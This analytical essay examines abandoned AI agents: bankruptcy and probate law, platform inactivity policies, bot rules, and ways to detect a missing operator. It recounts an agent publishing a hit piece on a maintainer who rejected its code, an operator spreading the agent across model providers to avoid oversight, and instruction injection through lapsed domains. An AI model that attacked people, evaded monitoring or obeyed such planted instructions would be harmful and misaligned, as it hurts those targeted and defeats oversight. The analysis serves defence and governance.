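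A Chapter 7 trustee may run the business only with the court's permission, so the trustee ought to stop the agents promptly, but may not know they exist. American bankruptcy forms ask for the company's bank accounts and unfinished contracts. A contract with Amazon would be listed, but it wouldn't show that agents on Amazon's servers were emailing people about debts.

Bankruptcy can also delay the host in shutting down an agent. A host can normally suspend an account soon after a missed payment, but once the company has filed for bankruptcy, creditors generally need the court's permission to collect old debts or cancel contracts. The trustee has 60 days to take over the cloud contract, in this case until 30 April, unless the court allows longer. If the trustee does nothing, the law treats the contract as rejected and the host can end it. An agent could therefore keep running for up to two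 months because nobody has made a decision, though a trustee with little cash has good reason to drop the contract sooner.

British law leads to a similar result through different rules. A cloud host can't cut off a company in administration merely because the company has become insolvent, but it can if new charges stay unpaid for 28 days. The administrator will therefore pay for servers that help to sell the business and stop paying for the others.

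Hosts may let a large customer build up unpaid bills before it fails. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, reportedly owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million when it collapsed in May 2025. A small company would have lost its servers long before it owed that much.

The trustee then sells any assets that have a market, such as code, patents and customer lists. If a buyer wants the agents as a going business, the trustee has a reason to keep them running until the sale. Smartlabs used a common alternative to bankruptcy, in which the failing company transfers its assets to a separate entity that sells them for the creditors. According to Stacey on IoT, the entity was called SmartLabs (ABC) LLC.

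Customer data can be part of the sale. If the company's privacy policy promised not to pass on personal data, an American bankruptcy court normally appoints an independent ombudsman to advise it before it approves a sale that would break the promise. The genetic testing company 23andMe went through this process in 2025 with the data of about 15 million customers. An agent's memory could raise the same problem and be harder to assess, because it may contain anything people wrote in their emails.

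When the process ends, the company may dissolve. In England, anything a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown under a rule called *bona vacantia*, Latin for ownerless goods. This includes the money in its bank account, so its cards stop working. The Crown can refuse property, and it is unlikely to want a rented server it would have to pay for. A computer in an office cupboard needs no monthly payment to its maker, so an agent could keep running on it after the company dissolves. Whoever clears the office will probably unplug it.

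Many small companies never go through any of this. The founders find other jobs and stop filing the annual paperwork, and eventually the authorities strike the company off the register. Nobody lists what it was running. If a founder put the first server on a personal card and forgot about it, dissolving the company won't stop the payments, and the agent could keep running for as long as the founder keeps activating new cards.

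### What the law asks of a maker that disappears

*I don’t Want You to Die* (2025), a study of children's companion robots, describes the industry as in an "alarming regulatory vacuum". This is too strong for the United States, where children's privacy rules cover such robots and the FTC can act against unfair treatment of customers. But as Consumer Reports points out, American law has no clear rule on how long a maker must support a connected device.

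Buyers can rarely find out in advance how long a connected device will receive software updates. In November 2024, the FTC published *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting*, a survey of 184 connected products. For nearly 89% of them, the maker's product page didn't disclose how long updates would last. The survey didn't measure how long makers actually provided updates, and a company could still fail before the end of the support period it promised.

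Article 13 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer comply with the Act to inform the authorities before it closes. It must also tell users, by any means available and as far as possible. Manufacturers must deal with security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The Act covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, along with the maker's own cloud services that a product needs to function. Most of its duties apply from December 2027.

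Under this rule, Insteon should have told its customers before shutting down its servers. The rule is hard to enforce because a fine does little to deter a company with no money, and the people who would send the notice may already have lost their jobs. It also covers only manufacturers. A company that builds an agent solely for its own use isn't putting a product on the market, so it normally wouldn't have to give this notice.

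Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to keep the system's technical documents available to the authorities for ten years after putting it on the market. Each member state must decide how those documents will remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or stops operating. An investigator could then find out how a failed company's system was designed, but the documents wouldn't necessarily show where copies of it were still running. The article also doesn't cover an ordinary customer-service agent like the bicycle shop's.

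Neither provision requires a failing company to switch off its agents, cancel their credentials or name someone who can, set aside money for an orderly shutdown, or give customers the code they would need to carry on. Some of these requirements would be easy to add. Companies filing for bankruptcy already have to list every bank account on a form, and they could also be required to list which automated systems are running, what those systems can access and who has the passwords.

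## Do platforms close the accounts of dead or absent owners?

An abandoned agent works through accounts that other companies provide, such as a mailbox, a social media profile or a code repository. Even if nobody can reach the agent's program, those companies could stop much of what it does by closing the accounts. Google, Microsoft and X can close an account that has gone unused for long enough, while Facebook and GitHub wait until somebody reports a death.

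The table compares Google's policy on inactive accounts, Microsoft's (2019) account activity policy, X's *Inactive account policy*, Meta's *Memorialization* and GitHub's policy on deceased users. The Facebook row also draws on Digital Death Directory's *Facebook*, a page in a University of Manitoba guide.

| Platform | Trigger | Warning | Result | What counts as activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, personal accounts | Two years without use | Emails to the account and any recovery address | Google may delete the account and its contents | Actions while signed in, such as reading email; a current subscription |
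| Microsoft | Two years without a sign-in | None mentioned | Microsoft may close the account | Signing in; a current subscription or unspent balance |
| X | "Prolonged inactivity", with no fixed period | None mentioned | X may remove the account | Logging in, which X asks for every 30 days |
| Facebook | A friend or relative reports the death, with proof | None needed | Memorial profile, or deletion if the owner chose it | Not relevant |
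| GitHub | A relative, successor or other authorised person asks | None needed | Depends on the request, such as moving public code or cancelling billing | Not relevant |

### Does an agent's activity count?

An inactive account is a reasonable sign of an absent owner if only the owner can use it. But an agent can keep reading mail and posting for years after the owner has gone, and none of the three inactivity policies specifies whether use by a program counts as activity.

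Suppose the bicycle seller had run her shop from a free personal Gmail account. Her agent would probably keep the account open, because it collects the mail every fifteen minutes and Google's policy lists reading email as an example of activity. The policy refers to actions "you take", which could mean that only the owner's actions count, but a rule that ignored separate mail programs would also delete the accounts of many living people who use them to read Gmail.

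A current subscription bought through the account also keeps it active, even if the owner does nothing else with it, as Gizmodo's *Log Into Your Old Google Accounts Before They're Deleted* (2023) explained. The rule doesn't apply to accounts that an employer set up, so it would never affect the departed manager's weekly summary.

Microsoft requires a sign-in to keep an account open, which is harder for an agent to do by accident. A program usually signs in once and then works with a token that it renews in the background, and the policy doesn't specify whether a renewal counts as a sign-in. The policy's exceptions may matter more. An account stays open if it has published an app in Microsoft's store, or for as long as it has an unspent gift balance. Microsoft closes Outlook.com mailboxes sooner, after one year of inactivity, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service.

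X judges inactivity by logins, and a program that posts through the API doesn't log in the way a person does, so an agent could post every hour and still count as inactive. An older version of Twitter's *Inactive account policy* also counted posts, asking users to log in and tweet within six months of their last update. But the company has enforced these rules loosely. According to Telangana Today's *Twitter to take out inactive accounts soon* (2023), when Musk announced a purge in May 2023, he described its targets as accounts with "no activity at all for several years", which would have excluded a bot that was still posting.

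The clearest evidence that automated use counts as activity comes from a much smaller system, the University of Minnesota's own copy of GitHub's software. The university reviews dormant accounts every quarter. Its *GitHub Enterprise Server Community Guidelines* define an account as dormant only if, among other conditions, it has used no access token or SSH key (credentials that programs often use) for 90 days. An agent that uses its token at least once every 90 days therefore prevents its owner's account from being classed as dormant.

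Google introduced its two-year limit mainly to stop people from breaking into forgotten accounts. Google's *Updating our inactive account policies* reports that abandoned accounts were at least ten times less likely than active ones to have two-step verification. The limit suits that purpose and should also remove many dormant agents, because their accounts are inactive, but it does not remove agents that are still sending messages and issuing refunds.

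Even a limit that ignored automated use would come late, since few agents in the lifetime model's first example are still running after two years. It would matter more in the model's mixed population of fragile and durable agents, where nearly a third are.

### A warning the owner can arrange

Google also lets people decide in advance what should happen to their accounts if they stop using them. In Inactive Account Manager, the owner chooses an inactivity period of 3, 6, 12 or 18 months and names up to ten people to be notified (Google, 2021). Google warns the owner a month before the period ends. If the owner doesn't respond, Google notifies the contacts and gives them a link to download whatever data the owner chose to share.

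This could alert somebody to an abandoned agent within months, because a contact who downloads the mail would find the agent's replies. The contact gets a copy of the data but cannot log in, so stopping the agent would take another step.

The agent may also prevent the warning. To judge whether an account is active, Google looks at recent sign-ins, recorded activity, use of Gmail and "Android check-ins", a phone's routine contact with Google's servers. Its help page gives the Gmail app as an example of Gmail use but doesn't say whether a program that fetches mail counts. If it does, the seller's contacts would hear nothing until the agent stopped. A phone left on its charger might also delay the notice, since it can check in without anyone touching it.

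### When somebody reports a death

A platform can act on a reported death even when an agent's posts make the owner look active, but someone has to make the report. On Facebook, a friend or relative must identify the account and supply proof such as a death certificate, an obituary or a memorial card. If the owner made no choice in advance, Facebook then adds "Remembering" to the name and keeps the profile as it was.

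Nobody can log in to a memorial profile, not even the "legacy contact" the owner may have chosen to look after it. According to the Digital Death Directory, that person can change the profile picture or pin a post but can't read or send messages. Meta says it memorializes profiles partly to protect them against attempted logins. Its policy doesn't mention programs the owner had already connected, so an agent with a valid token might lose access immediately or keep it for a while.

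A shop's business page is more at risk, because Facebook removes a page when it memorialises the page's only administrator. Manila Bulletin's *What happens to your Facebook account after you die* also reports this. If the bicycle seller was the only administrator, a friend who reported her death would also end whatever the agent was doing on the page.

X has no memorial profiles. According to Digital Death Directory's *X (Twitter)*, a close relative or the estate can have a dead user's account deactivated by sending identification and a death certificate, but X gives nobody access to it. If no one asks, the account stays up until X removes it for inactivity.

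GitHub lets a user name a successor, who can archive or transfer the user's public repositories after the user dies. According to GitHub's *Personal repository access and collaboration*, the successor must first wait 7 days after presenting a death certificate, or 21 days after presenting an obituary. The successor can't log in to the account or manage its private repositories, including any that hold an agent's code and settings. A relative or business partner can ask GitHub to take other action, such as cancelling the billing.

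GitHub's terms of service allow a "machine account", used only for automated tasks, if a human sets it up and accepts responsibility for what it does. The terms for these accounts don't cover that person's death. GitHub also doesn't release a username just because the account looks idle, reasoning that an account with no visible activity may still be in use. According to a reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and programs, had no inactivity rule at the time.

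It is hard to get proof of death for someone a project knows only by username. In Fedora's *Is there a policy for passed away contributors?*, a discussion among volunteers who maintain a version of the Linux operating system, one participant argues that they "can't realistically know for sure" without legal notice, since people make mistakes and some may lie. He would instead apply the ordinary rule for inactive contributors. That is sensible for a person who has stopped contributing, but it doesn't catch an account that an agent keeps active.

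### Rules written for bots

Wikipedia has dealt with unattended bots for two decades. Under its bot policy, a bot loses its authorisation when neither the bot nor its operator has edited or taken any other logged action for two years. Wikipedia first gives a week's notice on a public noticeboard and on the operator's talk page. It then treats the bot's approvals as expired and removes its "bot flag", a status that relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. An operator who comes back has to apply for approval again.

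The rule removes dormant permissions only when both the bot and its operator are inactive, so it never applies to a bot that is still editing after its operator has gone. Wikipedia's Bot Activity Monitor has a similar gap. It checks whether bots have edited recently, mostly so that operators learn of crashes, and doesn't flag a bot that keeps running normally without its operator.

Some Wikimedia wikis come closer to testing whether a person still operates a bot. Their policy requires operators to answer comments themselves, without automated scripts, and administrators can block a bot whose operator doesn't reply. This is one of the few rules that an AI agent can't satisfy just by continuing to run. But nobody checks compliance on a schedule, so an operator's absence goes unnoticed until someone asks a question.

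Switching off a useful bot can slow the work it was doing. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) measured this effect for ClueBot NG, a volunteer-run bot that finds and reverses vandalism on the English Wikipedia. The bot went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. During these outages, the typical time before someone reversed a bad edit almost doubled, though people and other tools did eventually reverse those edits.

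That result comes from one bot on a site with many human patrollers, and the bot's operators were around to restart it. It suggests that Wikipedia could cope with losing an abandoned bot. It also suggests why nobody is eager to block one that still works, since blocking it creates extra work for other volunteers.

Toolforge, the Wikimedia Foundation's free hosting service for volunteers' bots and tools, lets a volunteer apply to take over a tool whose maintainers have stopped responding. A committee decides whether to approve the request. Adoption keeps the tool running and gives it an operator again. This works because the tools are open source and their users know where to apply. Neither is true of a company's forgotten agent, though the company could run a similar scheme internally.

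GitHub lets people schedule programs to run on its machines, which is a common way of running small agents. In a public repository, it automatically disables the schedule after 60 days without activity. A script that only checks a website and sends an email will stop after two months unless somebody changes its code or does something else in the repository. A script that saves its results to the repository creates activity every time it runs, so it can continue indefinitely. Developers have also published small add-ons that keep schedules running by making an automatic change just before the deadline. Private repositories have no such limit.

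GitHub has a second rule that applies regardless of activity. If an organisation removes the member who last edited a program's schedule, GitHub disables that schedule until someone else with the right permissions edits it. If the departed manager's weekly summary had run on such a schedule, it would have stopped when his employer removed him, and his colleagues would have had to decide whether they wanted it. This is probably the best model for workplace agents, because the employer already knows when someone leaves. It won't help when a sole trader dies, because there is no employer to remove her.

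### What heirs and executors may do

Relatives often start by logging in with the owner's passwords. Digital Seams' *What happens to your online accounts when you die?*, a personal blog post, suggests that leaving passwords in a password manager or a notebook may be easier than relying on the law. With the seller's passwords, her family could shut down the agent in an afternoon. They may not be allowed to log in, though, because many platforms' terms forbid it.

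Most American states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law from 2015. Under the act, a choice the dead person made through a platform's own tool, such as Inactive Account Manager, overrides their will, and the will overrides the platform's terms of service. An executor can get the contents of emails and private messages only if the dead person consented. The platform may hand over a copy of the data instead of opening the account.

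Several provisions of the Act affect AI agents, although it was not drafted with them in mind. An executor can ask a platform to close the account, which ends the agent's use of it. The executor may also access a computer that the dead person owned and the files on it, so an agent running on a home laptop is easier to deal with than one on a rented server. The Act forbids executors to use their authority to impersonate the dead person. An executor who knowingly leaves the agent answering customers in the seller's name may be doing this, although no court seems to have ruled on the point.

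Keeping the agent for a while could be reasonable if the business is worth selling. Under the Uniform Probate Code, another American model law that a minority of states follow, an executor may continue an unincorporated business for up to four months to preserve its value. The agent could presumably answer customers then if it wrote on behalf of the estate. Its authority would come from the executor's power to run the business, not from access to the mailbox.

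Germany's highest civil court made a similar distinction between access and use. In 2018 it ruled that the parents of a girl who had died inherited her contract with Facebook and could see her account. Facebook sent them a USB stick holding a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court ruled that this wasn't enough and that Facebook had to let the parents move around the account as their daughter had, except for actively using it. On that reasoning, an heir could read everything an agent had posted from such an account, but the ruling gives the heir no right to have the agent post more.

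Someone must also take responsibility for what the agent did before anyone found it. Under American law, a human assistant's authority to act for an employer generally ends when the assistant learns that the employer has died. An AI model can read a condolence message in the inbox, but software isn't a legal person and has no authority of its own to lose. If the bicycle shop's agent refunds €40 in April, the estate will probably have to accept the loss, because the customer received the money from the shop's account in the ordinary way. The executor would have more reason to dispute a larger or more unusual payment.

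### Agents meant to speak for the dead

Some designers want accounts to stay active after their owners die. At the end of 2025, Meta received a patent on using a language model to simulate a user who is absent from a social network, for example because of a long break or death. The model would learn from the person's past activity and could then respond to other users' posts. Meta told Business Insider in February 2026 that it had no plans to pursue the idea. Simulating dead users would reverse Facebook's current practice, in which even a legacy contact can't send messages from a dead person's account.

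*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2025) examines AI agents that represent a dead person and, unlike a recording, can produce new material. Morris works at Google DeepMind, and Brubaker's earlier research helped Facebook design its legacy contacts. A person might set up their own generative ghost before dying, or relatives might build one afterwards. It might stay fixed at the time of death or keep changing with the news and the family's lives.

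They also distinguish a ghost that speaks as the dead person from one that speaks about them. The bicycle shop's agent speaks as its dead owner, though nobody chose it as a memorial. A customer who gets a cheerful reply about a delivery has no reason to think the sender is dead.

Morris and Brubaker see possible benefits, including comfort for mourners and income for the family if a ghost can do paid work. They also warn that a ghost could prolong grief, reveal things the dead person wanted kept private, or be taken over by criminals. Someone could also design one to harass people after his death. Each of these harms is easier to limit if a living person can change the ghost's instructions or shut it down.

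The dead person's consent doesn't give the ghost an operator. Suppose a woman sets up a ghost and leaves it to her daughter, who operates it for 30 years, paying for it and correcting it. If the daughter dies without passing it on, and a prepaid account keeps it running, the ghost becomes an abandoned agent even though it is still doing what its creator intended.

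## Could anyone tell that the operator is gone?

To recognise an abandoned agent, somebody has to know both that it is running and that its operator is gone, and usually different people know these two things. When the daughter dies, her family and her bank find out, but they may not know about the ghost. The companies that keep the ghost running can see that a program is active, but not that she is dead.

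### Who sees what

| Observer | What they can see | What they usually can't see | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Logins, payments, network traffic | What the program is for | Unpaid bills, reports of abuse |
| Model provider | Prompts, replies, how often a key is used | Whether anyone supervises the agent | Misuse of the model |
| Platform | Posts, sign-ins, complaints | The agent's machine and who pays for it | Complaints, spam |
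| Employer | Staff records, bills, logs | Agents that staff set up without telling anyone | Cost, security, liability |
| Customers and suppliers | The agent's messages, orders and payments | Anything behind them | Their own losses |
| Outside researchers | Public posts and their timing | Logins, payments, private messages | Scientific interest |

The bicycle shop's hosting company can see that nobody has logged in to the account since March and that the bill is still paid every month. The account of a satisfied customer with a reliable server would look the same, so the company has little reason to contact the customer.

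The model provider may have the best evidence without anyone there knowing it. If a supplier emails a shop to offer condolences on its owner's death, the shop's agent sends the message to the model with the rest of the mail. Providers check prompts for misuse, so they would have no reason to flag this one. Customers would also object if a provider searched their correspondence for signs that they had died.

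Customers and suppliers see only what the agent sends them or does on their websites, although this can reveal a lot about the software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares web agents by the timing of their requests, their network traffic and their behaviour in the browser. Claude's requests were fast and consistent across repeated trials, while Gemini's were slow but evenly spaced. AutoGen, a framework for building agents, left the longest gaps between events, probably because it calls the model before every action. A shop could use such differences to work out which product is visiting, but not whether the agent has been abandoned, because the product behaves the same way whether or not its operator is alive.

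Only the employer is likely to have both the evidence, in its staff records and logs, and a reason to act, because it pays for the agents and is responsible for what they do. Many employers can't yet combine these records. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, in which only 12.5% could consistently trace everything their agents did, from the first instruction to the outcome. In another survey, for the security company Aembit, 68% of organisations couldn't accurately tell agents' activity from people's. At such a company, an agent using a departed manager's login could pass for the manager. Both surveys come from companies that sell security products, so they may overstate the problem.

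When a sole trader dies, there is no employer who might check, so people will probably discover her agent through an unpaid bill, a complaint or a customer who knew her.

### Timing on Moltbook

Outside researchers have tried to infer from public posts whether a person is directing an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined 226,938 posts by agents from Moltbook's first two weeks. An agent that follows its heartbeat wakes at set intervals, which Li puts at four hours or more on Moltbook at the time, so its posts should be evenly spaced. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the spacing uneven.

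Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their average. An agent that posts at intervals of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2, while one that posts at intervals of 1, 2, 12 and 1 hours has a coefficient above 1, even though both average four hours. Li left out comments, because agents often write them in reaction to other posts, and classified only agents with at least five posts.

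| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous, regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced, irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li could apply this measure to 9,838 agents. The other 82% of the agents in the data had posted too few times to classify. Of the 9,838, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as under human influence.

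Five posts give only four intervals, very few for judging regularity. An agent that posts five times at completely random times has about a 13% chance of a coefficient below 0.5, so some of Li's autonomous agents may have looked regular by luck. The chance falls quickly as the number of posts rises, but Li doesn't report how many agents had close to the minimum number of posts.

Irregular timing isn't good evidence of a person either. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting at the end of their study, and 99 were irregular. They acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, and about a quarter of the intervals between their actions were shorter than a second, too short for a person to have been typing. The study included comments, so its result doesn't directly contradict Li's, but it shows that a script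 can have very irregular timing.

Li found no significant association between an agent's timing and either the promotional language in its posts or the kind of X account that owned it. Li concludes that these signals capture different aspects of human involvement. However, this means that neither of the other signals confirms the timing method, and Li acknowledges having no set of agents whose true status was known to check it against.

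Even a perfect version of the method would show only that an agent is automated, not that it has been abandoned. The timer that starts the bicycle shop's agent ran the same way before the shop's owner died. A change in one agent's pattern would be more informative. If an agent used to post occasionally at odd hours as well as on schedule, and the odd-hour posts stop, its operator may have stopped prompting it, but that could be because they are happy with how it works.

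### When every agent had to log in again

Moltbook accidentally provided a better test. It went offline on 31 January after security researchers found that anyone could read its database. Before coming back on 3 February, it reset every agent's access token, so operators had to authenticate their agents again. Li describes this as a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart.

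Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in Li's main classification, but 87.7% is much higher than either. The rate was probably higher among early posters because people who were actively using their agents noticed the shutdown and reconnected them first.

Li gives conflicting accounts of what happened to the regular agents. In one passage, Li says their operators had to notice the shutdown and authenticate them again. In another, Li attributes a later rise in the share of autonomous agents, from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, to agents that "required no manual reconfiguration". If some agents could resume without a person, the reset didn't test whether those agents had operators.

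Li also followed 629 agents that looked autonomous in the first part of the study and found that 474 (75.4%) posted nothing in the later part. Li suggests that many were abandoned experiments, which may be right. But the first part seems to have run until about 5 February, two days after the restart. Some of the 474 could have reconnected, posted and then gone quiet, so 75.4% may overstate the share that failed to return after the reset. Li doesn't give the same figure for irregular agents, and most of Moltbook's early agents soon stopped posting anyway.

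Forced re-authentication is still a stronger test than timing, because it requires a step that an agent on a heartbeat doesn't normally take. A researcher with the site's records could list every agent active in the week before the reset and count how many had returned a month later. Those that hadn't returned would include agents with no operator and agents whose operators were alive but had lost interest.

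An agent could also pass the test without a person if it controls the email and X accounts that Moltbook uses for confirmation. To confirm that the operator is alive, a site needs to ask for something the agent can't reach, such as a code sent to a phone. The site should also let the agent keep running until a deadline, because resetting the tokens first cuts off every agent whose operator is on holiday.

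### Tools that look for missing owners

Companies already use software to find machines and accounts that nobody is looking after. Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* describes a tool that reviews a customer's cloud projects, usually over the previous 30 days. The tool checks API calls, network traffic, running machines, storage, billing and whether each project's owners have been active.

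If a project is busy but all its owners have left the company or been inactive on the project for 90 days, the tool recommends assigning a new owner. This rule is designed for projects like these, which platforms' inactivity limits miss. It might fail if the agent uses its owner's personal login, since the agent's activity could then look like the owner's.

The tool has another rule for projects with low usage, which it defines as the least active 10% in an organisation with more than 50 projects. It recommends deleting those where no program has used an access token for 180 days. Because the rule ranks projects against each other, the bottom 10% will contain some projects even if a company has abandoned none, and it includes only the least active of the abandoned ones if the company has abandoned half.

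Google doesn't publish an error rate for either rule. *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021) reports that the sports retailer Decathlon deleted 775 projects after testing the tool, and quotes a Decathlon security officer as saying "no one complained!" This is encouraging, but nobody would complain about the deletion of a project whose owner has vanished. Melnyk and Inamov also note that quiet projects are hard to judge because some are quiet by design, such as one that exists only to hold an access token.

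The recommendations go to the customer's own project owners and administrators. For the bicycle shop, that would be the dead woman.

In *iCSI* (2017), Kim, Zeng and colleagues at IBM tested a system for finding inactive virtual machines and measured its errors. They tested it on about 750 machines in IBM's data centres, recording each machine's running programs, processor and memory use, logins and network connections every four hours for four weeks.

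The system first identifies obviously inactive machines, such as those with no logins for three months, no important programs and no outside connections. For the rest, it infers each machine's purpose from the programs running on it. A machine-learning model then classifies the machine as active or inactive using the signs that matter for that purpose, such as logins for a development machine or network use for a backup machine. If a machine classified as inactive is connected to an active one, the system reclassifies it as active.

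Kim and colleagues compared the system's results with what the machines' users told them. The system correctly identified 90% of the active machines but classed the other 47 as inactive. Without the check on network connections, it would have classed 69 active machines as inactive. About 81% of the machines it classed as active were in fact active. These figures imply that it wrongly classed roughly a third of the inactive machines as active.

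These error rates may not apply to abandoned machines, because Kim and colleagues relied on users to tell them whether each machine was in use, and a machine whose user had disappeared would have had nobody to answer. The system also isn't meant to detect a missing operator and, like the comatose-server studies, would probably miss a server where an abandoned agent was still working.

In a later IBM project, the result depended heavily on the method. Yang, Arora and colleagues (*Optimizing IT FinOps and Sustainability through Unsupervised Workload Characterization*) grouped thousands of virtual machines by their processor, memory, network and disk use, without asking anyone which were in use. Their method classed 35.6% as unproductive because they had stayed in the least active group for a week. Fixed thresholds of the kind that cloud companies recommend flagged only 1.1%. Yang and colleagues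 think the thresholds are too cautious, and note that 35.6% is close to earlier estimates of comatose servers. They had no independent record to check either number against, and a machine that works once a month would look unproductive in most weeks.

Microsoft's Azure Sentinel page *AI Agents* describes a simpler approach for AI agents. Security staff can run a query that lists agents whose owners have left the organisation or had their accounts disabled. The page recommends giving each of these agents a new owner. The query uses staff and account records instead of guessing from activity, so it should make few mistakes about who has left, though the page gives no error rate. It can't find agents whose owners still work at the company but have forgotten them, and it could also list an agent that a colleague has been looking after informally.

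### An agent with an unknown operator

A case from February 2026 shows how little an outsider can learn about an agent's operator. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then looked through his earlier contributions and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February and lists the agent's deployer as unknown. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent stayed active on GitHub while nobody claimed responsibility for it. Shambaugh investigated what he could in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog.

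The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on OpenClaw with its own virtual machine and accounts, and the operator gave it very little guidance. The operator also switched between models from different providers, so that no single provider could see everything the agent did.

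MJ Rathbun therefore had an operator the whole time. If that person had died the day before the post appeared, Shambaugh would have seen much the same thing for those first few days. The hosting company presumably knew whose card paid for the machine, but Shambaugh had no way of telling which company that was. The operator of an agent that has just attacked someone also has a good reason to stay quiet, so silence is especially poor evidence of abandonment in the cases that attract the most attention.

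### What an outsider can check

An outsider can write to the agent's contact address, but a reply proves little because the agent may have written it. The bicycle shop's agent would reply within fifteen minutes. Calling a number from a business register is a better test, since the agent probably doesn't control that phone.

Old software is another sign. Some servers reveal which version of a program they run, so an outsider may be able to see that nobody has installed an important security fix for a year. But many active operators neglect updates, and a server that updates itself can stay current long after its operator has gone.

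A platform can learn more from complaints than a single customer can, because it can see whether a shop ignored one complaint or fifty. The agent can hide this pattern by sending each customer a polite reply, so whether its behaviour changed after people complained would be more informative than whether it replied.

Unanswered messages, uninstalled updates and unresolved complaints are stronger evidence together than separately that an operator is gone. But they are weaker evidence than three independent signs would be, because an operator who is merely busy or ill may neglect all three at once.

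### How many false alarms to expect

Even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly agents that still have an operator, because they far outnumber abandoned ones. Suppose a host has 10,000 customer agents on its machines, of which 200 (2%) are abandoned, and a test flags 90% of abandoned agents and wrongly flags 10% of attended ones. It would flag 180 abandoned agents and 980 attended ones. All three percentages are assumptions, though the 10% is close to the rate at which IBM's system misjudged active machines.

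The test would flag 180 abandoned agents and 980 attended ones, or more than five attended agents for each abandoned one. If the host shut down every agent on the list, it would cut off 980 customers who had done nothing wrong. The ratio depends heavily on how common abandonment is:

| Assumed share of agents that are abandoned | Attended agents flagged for each abandoned one | The same, if the test wrongly flags only 1% of attended agents |
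|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The host could instead email the 1,160 flagged customers and shut down only the agents of those who don't reply. Suppose 95% of the living operators reply, and 20% of the abandoned agents reply to the email themselves. The host would then shut down 144 abandoned agents and 49 attended ones. But customers who never log in probably don't read the host's emails either. If only half of the living operators replied, the host would shut down 490 attended agents, more than three for each abandoned one.

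An employer can avoid most of these false alarms by starting with agents whose builders have left. If 30% of those agents are abandoned, the same test flags about one attended agent for every four abandoned ones. The employer can also ask the builder's old team about each agent before acting.

If nobody on the team knows who is responsible for the agent, the employer can switch it off and see who objects. IT Brew's *Boo! Beware the ghost admin!* reports similar advice about forgotten accounts from Erich Kron of the security company KnowBe4, who suggests disabling them and waiting a few months before deleting them, in case something still depends on them. A colleague who complains that the weekly summary has stopped may never have been responsible for the agent, but could take it over.

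## Who takes over what is left behind? Abandoned domains, storage and credentials

A colleague who adopts the weekly summary is about the best successor an abandoned agent could have, because she knows what it does and takes it over openly. Others can take over what an agent leaves behind without anyone's permission. A lapsed domain name goes back on sale, a deleted account name may become available, and a leftover credential works for anyone who has a copy.

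Arguably, an abandoned agent matters mainly because someone else might take it over. The argument is strongest for dormant agents like the many that Arrakis found, because they do nothing until somebody starts them. It is weaker for an agent that is still issuing refunds, which can lose money without being taken over.

### Dangling references

A dangling reference is a link, address or name that is still in use but points to a resource its owner has given up and someone else can claim. Suppose a freelance developer set up the bicycle shop's agent and had it download its instructions every morning from a page on his own website, so that he could improve them for all his clients at once. He changes careers and stops paying for the domain. For a few months the download fails, and the agent uses its last copy. Then a stranger registers the name for about $12 and posts new instructions at the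 old address. The next morning, the agent downloads and follows them.

The stranger could use the new page to instruct the agent to approve every refund request up to its €40 limit, without breaking into the server or stealing a password. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the new owner of a domain can get a valid certificate for it. The agent could reject the new page only if it checked for something the stranger lacks, such as the developer's cryptographic signature.

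Moltbook's agents depend on one address for their heartbeat instructions. If Moltbook let its domain lapse, which nothing suggests it will, the next owner could send instructions to every agent that still checked in. That may be about 12,000 agents in a week, judging by the activity De Marzo and colleagues recorded.

### An old registry address for $20

The security company watchTowr has run several experiments that show how much software keeps contacting addresses after their owners have left. One involved WHOIS, a service for finding a domain's registered owner. The WHOIS server for .mobi domains had moved to a new address some years earlier, and the old domain seems to have lapsed in December 2023. watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) describes how the company bought the old domain for $20. On 30 August 2024, watchTowr started a server there that named watchTowr as the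 owner of every domain queried.

More than 76,000 IP addresses sent queries within a couple of hours. By 4 September, the server had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems, including mail servers belonging to governments and armed forces. These systems still queried the old address because programmers usually write a WHOIS server's address directly into their software, and many programs were never updated with the new one.

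Some certificate authorities also used the old server. Before they issue a certificate for a website, they may look up the domain's owner in WHOIS and email that person for confirmation. When watchTowr tested this with GlobalSign, a large authority, it listed a watchTowr email address as a valid contact for microsoft.mobi. Google later petitioned the industry's rule-making forum to stop authorities from using WHOIS this way.

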